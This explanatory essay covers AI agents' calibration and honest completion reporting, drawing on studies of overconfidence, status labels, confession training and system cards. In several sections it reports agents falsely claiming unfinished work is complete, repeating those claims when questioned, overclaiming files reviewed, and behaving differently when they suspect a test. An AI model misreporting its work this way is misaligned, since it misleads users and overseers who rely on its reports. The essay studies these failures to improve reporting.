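Good calibration alone does not make a report useful, though. An agent that said 66.5% about every task would be perfectly calibrated here, but its user could not tell which tasks to check. Suppose half the requests are clear, with a 98% chance of a correct reading, and half are vague, with a 42% chance, so the average is still 70%. An agent that could distinguish the two kinds would report about 93% for the clear requests and 40% for the vague ones, and its Brier score would fall from 0.223 to 0.152. The user could then focus review on the vague half.

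Researchers call this second ability discrimination. They usually score it as Advani scored the AI judges, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating successes from failures. Anyone with records of how an agent's past predictions turned out can correct its calibration, but adjusting the numbers can't fix a lack of discrimination.

### A better report on the lost customers

The original report read "The query ran. The totals reconcile. The answer is 420. Done." A report that was honest about its uncertainty might read like this (the new figures are invented too):

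> **420 customers cancelled last quarter.** I counted accounts with a cancellation date in the quarter, taking "lost" to mean "cancelled". If you meant customers who stopped paying, the figure is about 1,570, because another 1,150 accounts are still open but made no payment all quarter. I checked that the monthly cancellations add up to 420 and that no account appears twice, using the same accounts table for both checks. I did not check whether some of the 1,150 are on free plans, or which definition the finance team uses. There is about a two in three chance that 420 is the figure you want, and most of the doubt is about what "lost" means.

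This takes perhaps half a minute to read, and the manager can settle the matter from the second paragraph without opening the database. That paragraph also shows that the choice of reading matters. If the other reading had given 424, the manager could have ignored it.

The line giving the probability is probably the least useful. Two in three is a reason to worry, but the manager can't tell from it what to do, and can answer the question about "lost" far better than the agent can estimate the answer.

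An agent that never thought of the second reading couldn't write the second paragraph, but it could still write the first. It needs no doubt about the task to describe its calculation in terms of the data, as in "I counted accounts with a cancellation date in the quarter", and a manager who had other customers in mind might well notice the difference. It can also say which table the checks used. So part of an honest report doesn't depend on the agent's self-knowledge, and software could even fill in some of it from the record of the run. In experiments by Law and colleagues, people judged false claims about data better when they could see the steps behind a number, which gives some support to including these details.

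By a rough calculation, one line could save far more time than it takes to read. With the chances above, the agent misreads 30 of 100 requests. If the line takes a minute to read and exposes half of those misreadings, and repairs still take 15 minutes early or 240 minutes late, the user spends 100 minutes reading and saves 15 × 225 = 3,375 minutes of repair. Nobody has measured how many misreadings such a line would expose, but it would take more time than it saved only if it exposed fewer than one in sixty.

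### How well agents predict their own success

The last line of a completion report needs to give the estimated chance of success, but agents' own estimates have been far too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 hard tasks from real software projects. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, partway through, or after inspecting the finished code. It could read files but couldn't run tests.

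| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

An agent that always estimated a 73% chance of success when the true rate was 35% would have a Brier score of 0.372, compared with 0.228 for one that always estimated 35%.

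In all three models, the estimates were slightly better at separating successes from failures before the work than after it. The differences could easily be due to chance, so this is only suggestive, but one case, in which the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, shows how it might happen. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was getting the exact name of an internal setting right with nothing to look it up in. After seeing the finished code, the agent raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed. Seeing plausible work seems to have raised the agent's confidence, as it does people's.

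Doubt during the work was no better a guide to failure. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet".

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found nearly the opposite on easier software tasks. They asked the working agent for an estimate after every tool call, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The prompts may explain the difference, since the other study told its monitoring agent to look for signs of confusion. Seeing more of the work did not reliably improve the estimates. Only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at distinguishing success from failure at the end than at the first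 step.

Overconfidence also affects the decisions models make. In one experiment, researchers offered a model nine tasks in a row, and it had an even chance of being able to do each one. It could decline any task, but if it accepted, it earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many tasks. Some learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share of tasks it accepted to about half, which is the ideal, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

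That experiment gave the models prompt, accurate feedback after every task they took on. An agent that misreads a request usually gets no feedback, and if the manager thanks it for the 420, that feedback is wrong.

#### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing agent to look for faults before estimating the probability that the code worked. In one task, a library catalogue was supposed to return a new kind of book identifier, but the code failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given 85%. The fault-finding reviewer had followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and given 25%.

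Across all tasks, the average gap between stated and actual success (measured within bands of similar confidence) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

The new prompt mostly made GPT less confident across the board. It lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on correct code and 12 points on faulty code, so rescaling the original estimates would have worked better. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on faulty code than on correct code, which suggests that the search found real problems, though the evidence for each model is weak.

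Telling a reviewer to look for faults would also help more with some errors than others. A reviewer told to find bugs in the manager's query might test for duplicate accounts and time zones and still take "lost" to mean "cancelled". To catch that kind of misreading, the prompt would have to tell the reviewer to consider what else the request could mean.

Agreement between models is weak evidence here that their predictions are right. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

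### Status reports and handovers

Some agent software requires the agent to report its progress as it works, not only at the end, and uses these reports to decide whether to continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents can do this. They added one rule to the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, requiring the agent to end every message to the customer with a label showing whether it was gathering information, ready to act, partly finished or finished. They determined the correct label by replaying the conversation and inspecting the resulting state of the system.

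Four of the eleven deployments (models with the settings they ran on) tested on the full set of telecom tasks almost always left out the label for the agent's current stage. Among those that usually gave one, accuracy depended on the stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Most of the wrong labels in the middle named a stage the agent had already passed. In the deployments with this weakness, 10% to 18% of the wrong labels in the middle marked the task as complete too early.

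Newer models had a different problem. GPT-6 Astra labelled every mid-task message correctly, once the researchers had removed some formatting that their strict scoring rejected. But when the task was complete, it said so only 48% of the time and otherwise named an earlier stage. Users might prefer this error to a false "done", but an agent that calls finished work unfinished about half the time will make people check it unnecessarily.

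Wang and colleagues then used short scripted tasks to vary the duty itself. They compared three requirements across nine deployments.

| Reporting duty | How often agents met it |
|---|---|
| Add a completion mark to the final reply | 99.0% |
| Write a status sentence at each stage | 43.7% |
| Add a machine-readable label at each stage | 57.4% |

The last two figures are low because, during the work, agents often skipped the report or called the next tool instead of reporting. At the final stage, they met all three duties at least 97% of the time. Telling agents which stage they were really at barely helped, so not knowing the stage can't be the whole explanation. Agents that do well on a final sign-off may therefore do badly at reporting problems as they arise, when a user could still change the agent's direction.

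Making software depend on such labels can also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In a further test, agents completed 40.8% of tasks when the software ended the session if a label was missing, compared with 53.8% under a rule that needed no label. The two setups also gave agents different instructions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

#### When another system takes over

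Agents reported unfinished work as complete far more often when they were told that another system would finish it and no longer had the tool to do so themselves. Suppose an agent is asked to move a meeting and notify the participants, and has only moved the meeting. In one version, it still has the tool for sending notices. In the other, the researchers have removed that tool and added a field saying that another system will handle the step. Nobody had notified the participants in either version, but the share of responses that reported the whole task complete rose from 6.2% in the first to 64.4% in the second.

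It would be unfair to call all of these reports lies. When an agent has moved a meeting but the mail system has yet to send the notices, the agent may take "completed" to mean that nothing remains for it to do, which is true. The user will take it to mean that the participants know about the new time. The agent has slightly misread what it has a duty to report, and it could avoid this by saying "The meeting is moved. The notices have not gone out yet; the mail system is due to send them." Wang and colleagues later varied the two changes separately, and each tended to increase false completion.

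Agents also report to each other, and their errors accumulate. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) adds a probability to each report and points out that calibration is especially important between agents, because the next agent acts on the number automatically. Suppose three agents work in sequence, each has an independent 66.5% chance of being right, and the final result is right only if all three are. The result will be right 29% of the time, but if each agent reports 95% confidence, the last one will calculate an 86% chance that the result is right.

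#### Asking again

Greenblatt found that agents usually admitted unfinished work when he asked them directly. Wang and colleagues found that if an agent had merely left out its status label, a separate question about the state of the task got the right answer in 98% of 2,654 requests. But if the agent had wrongly reported the task complete, it repeated the claim in all 820 follow-ups, across six deployments. Deleting the earlier wrong label, so that the agent had nothing to be consistent with, made almost no difference.

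"Are you sure?" is a poor question for finding misreadings, because an agent that has misread its task may have no doubts to report. "What did you count?" is better because it can bring out something the agent knows but hasn't mentioned.

### Getting a more honest number

One way to address the first factor is to sample several readings of a request before choosing one. For the lost customers, an agent could draft several definitions of "lost", run a query for each and compare the results. The ambiguity wouldn't matter if every count came out near 420, but if some came out at 1,570, the agent should ask the user which definition they meant or report both counts.

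*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple test for ambiguity in programming requests. It writes several programs for one request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks the user a question if the outputs differ. With ten people answering its questions, the share of short Python problems that GPT-4 solved at the first attempt rose from 71% to 81%. GPT-4 is now very old, and short problems are much simpler than work on a firm's database.

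The method works only if the samples differ, and they seldom did when the coding agents in *Confident and Wrong* had misread a task. Asking for readings that a different user might have intended seems more promising than rerunning the same prompt. Even then, if seven of ten drafts say "cancelled", that proportion reflects how people use the word in general more than the chance that this manager meant it, so it shouldn't be reported as a 70% probability.

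#### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain information that its words don't. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded the internal states of small open models when they chose an action, then trained a simple statistical classifier to predict task success from those states. They compared the classifier with two methods that use only the model's outputs. The table gives Brier scores for the largest of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The first row is calculated from the published success rates.

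| Source of the probability | Command-line tasks | Database questions | Python tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average success rate, for every task | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.250 |
| How probable the model found its own words | 0.218 | 0.197 | 0.247 |
| The pattern of those probabilities over the run | 0.196 | 0.176 | 0.231 |
| Internal states when choosing actions | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.216 |

The confidence the model stated in words was hardly better than giving the average every time. Estimates based on its internal states were clearly better, though the improvement was modest on the Python tasks.

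In principle this approach could help with misreadings, since the classifier is trained on whether the answer was right, not on whether the agent thought it was. But Mammen and colleagues don't separate misreadings from slips, and there may be no sign of doubt to detect if the agent never considered a second meaning. The classifier also needs a few hundred tasks with known outcomes, and these tasks took at most ten steps.

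#### Correcting the number from outside

If an agent has been right only 66% of the time when it reported 95% confidence, the software around it can display 66% instead. *SeekerGym* (2026) applies a more careful version of this correction to agents' estimates of what fraction of the relevant material they have found. The researchers compare these estimates with the true fractions on a separate set of cases, then put a range around each new estimate, wide enough to include the true fraction in a chosen share of cases. An agent whose estimates tend to be far off gets a wide range.

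Such a range would suit the file reviews in which agents often claimed full coverage, and the lost customers example too if the firm had records of what past users had meant. Without those records, the correction can only use whatever counted as success in the data, so if that was a passing test, the result is a well-calibrated estimate of whether the work passes tests.

#### Training models to admit shortfalls

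Developers can use the Brier score in training because it rewards honest probabilities. A model could earn one point for a correct answer and lose the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). It would then score best by answering correctly and stating how likely it was to be right. Kaddour and colleagues cite Damani and colleagues (2025), who build calibration into the reward this way.

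Training tasks usually have careful instructions, because a program has to grade the answers, so the first factor is close to 1. A model could become well calibrated on these tasks by learning to judge how well it did the work, then go on reporting 95% confidence to managers who write one-line requests. This is a guess about how the training would carry over, but it would be easy to test with deliberately vague requests.

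OpenAI has tried rewarding models for honest admissions. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 follow its answer with a second message reporting whether it had followed its instructions. This confession was rewarded only for honesty and could not lower the reward for the answer, so the model had no incentive to hide a shortcut. In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases. It already confessed fairly often before the training, and the training brought only a modest improvement.

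Separating the two rewards is a sensible response to apparent-success-seeking, where the model may lose reward by admitting a gap. It should help with overclaims, such as claims about files the agent never opened. When the agent has pursued the wrong goal, it can help only if the confession has to list how the agent interpreted each instruction, because the user might then catch a misreading that the agent can't.

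### What the newest system cards measure

Companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims" and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work. So both companies treat this as a safety problem, which is welcome, but the numbers are harder to interpret.

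According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an engineering guide to the June 2026 card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases in one test, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is a large improvement if it carries over to other work. But in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 left at least one file unopened in 53 of 100 reviews and misled the reader in 40 of those. The two tests measure different things, and a model that is honest about its code can apparently still be careless about how much it has read.

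*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the same card's account of 886 sessions of real use inside Anthropic with Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer restrictions. The recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

Later cards show no steady trend. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), also from September, gives that model the best scores so far on the company's broad audit of behaviour and says the company had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks and impossible ones. Impossible tasks are a good test of honest reporting because the only truthful report is an admission of failure. They don't test whether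 an agent reports accurately when it has misread the task, because in these tests the agent knows about the obstacle.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a finding from the November card for Mythos 5.2 that, in a biology exercise, the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and tended to overrate small variations on existing work. The finding concerns research ideas, but it suggests that one of the strongest models available can still be skilled at a task without being skilled at assessing the result.

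OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-6 Astra is broader. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. False claims of success may be among them, but the figure isn't a rate of false completion reports. The robot tests by Lyu and colleagues come closer. There, Astra correctly reported failure in 70.0% of its failed attempts, compared with 36.8% and 29.3% for Claude Opus 5 in its two harnesses. (Attempts that ended without any claim count against the agent in these figures.)

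Companies' own numbers also call for caution because they can lack detail and because models increasingly recognise tests. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card contained barely any information about its internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked an internal awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's card contains little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, ordinary users will see more false reports than the card suggests.

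### Whether readers use stated doubt

An honest report is only worth writing if it changes what the reader does. The best evidence comes from simpler settings than agents' work. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

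Hedged wording can reduce overreliance, and small differences in phrasing seem to matter. But a general hedge also lowers trust in correct answers, unless the AI hedges mostly when it is wrong.

The evidence on numerical confidence scores is more mixed. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people used an AI's predictions to guess whether strangers had high or low incomes. Seeing the AI's confidence for each case helped them trust it more when it was more reliable, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that to do better than the AI on doubtful cases, people need some knowledge it lacks, and participants had little such knowledge in this task.

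The manager is in a much better position. They can't do much with a two-in-three chance that 420 is right, but they know what they meant by "lost". A stated doubt should help most when it concerns something the reader can settle, which is another reason to put the rejected interpretation ahead of the probability. This is an inference from an experiment about incomes, and a direct test with agents' reports would be better evidence.

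#### If every report has a caveat

A common objection is that people stop reading warnings that appear everywhere. Doctors, for example, overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts in the studies of computerised prescribing that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed in 2006. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often reasonable.

The objection is right about generic caveats. Suppose an agent adds "please verify these results" to 90% of its correct work and 95% of its faulty work. A reader who put the chance of success at 66.5% should lower it to about 65% on seeing the caveat, a change too small to be useful. The Microsoft employees who complained about colleagues' notes asking them to verify AI output had noticed much the same problem.

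A specific statement such as "I counted accounts with a cancellation date" is useful even if every report includes one like it, because its content changes with the task. But an agent should limit the doubts it reports. It could list a dozen alternative readings of almost any request, most of them silly, and the user could easily miss the one that mattered. A reasonable rule would be to mention a reading only if a sensible user might have meant it and it would change the answer enough to affect a decision.

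Current agents are far from hedging too much. In Park's terminal tasks, they rarely hedged, whether the run passed or failed.

An honest report can also reassure reviewers too much. *The Checking Problem* found that reviewers in regulated firms could safely check about half as much once a tool cited its sources and stated its confidence. Checking less is safe if the stated confidence is accurate, but an agent that reports 95% confidence when its actual confidence is 66% encourages reviewers to check less while leaving the errors in.

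### Asking before starting

A misreading is cheapest to fix before the work begins. Let m be the chance that the agent has misread the request, q the minutes it takes the user to deal with a question beforehand, n the minutes it takes to read a stated doubt afterwards, and r the cost of redoing the work. If the user catches the misreading either way, asking first is better when

q < n + m × r.

With m at 0.3, n at 1 and r at 15, a question is worth asking if it takes less than 5.5 minutes of the user's time, including the interruption. For a clearer request, with m at 0.05, the limit drops to 1.75 minutes.

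But users may skim a report, while a question that stops the work gets an answer. If the user overlooks the stated doubt one time in five, and each error missed this way wastes 240 minutes later, the expected time lost by waiting for the report rises to 1 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 240) = 19 minutes. A question would then be worthwhile even if it were quite annoying.

Agents seldom stop to ask for clarification. In the SWE-chat logs, users pushed back far more often than agents asked. Not all of that pushback was about misread requests, but agents could probably ask a good deal more often before the questions caused more trouble than they prevented.

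Asking has its own problems. The agent has to notice the ambiguity, just as it does to report a doubt. It may also sit idle for hours while the manager is in meetings, whereas a report giving both figures, 420 and 1,570, would be ready when the manager came back. And some ambiguities appear only during the work. For example, an agent may not suspect that "lost" is unclear until it finds 1,150 open accounts with no payments.

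For a task like the manager's, where the second query takes seconds and nothing is hard to undo, the agent should probably run both versions and report both. If it is about to email the lost customers a discount, it should ask the manager first.

Before starting, the agent can also post one line, such as "Counting accounts with a cancellation date last quarter", and carry on without waiting for a reply. This takes less effort and doesn't require the agent to notice a problem. A manager who happens to be looking can stop it at once.
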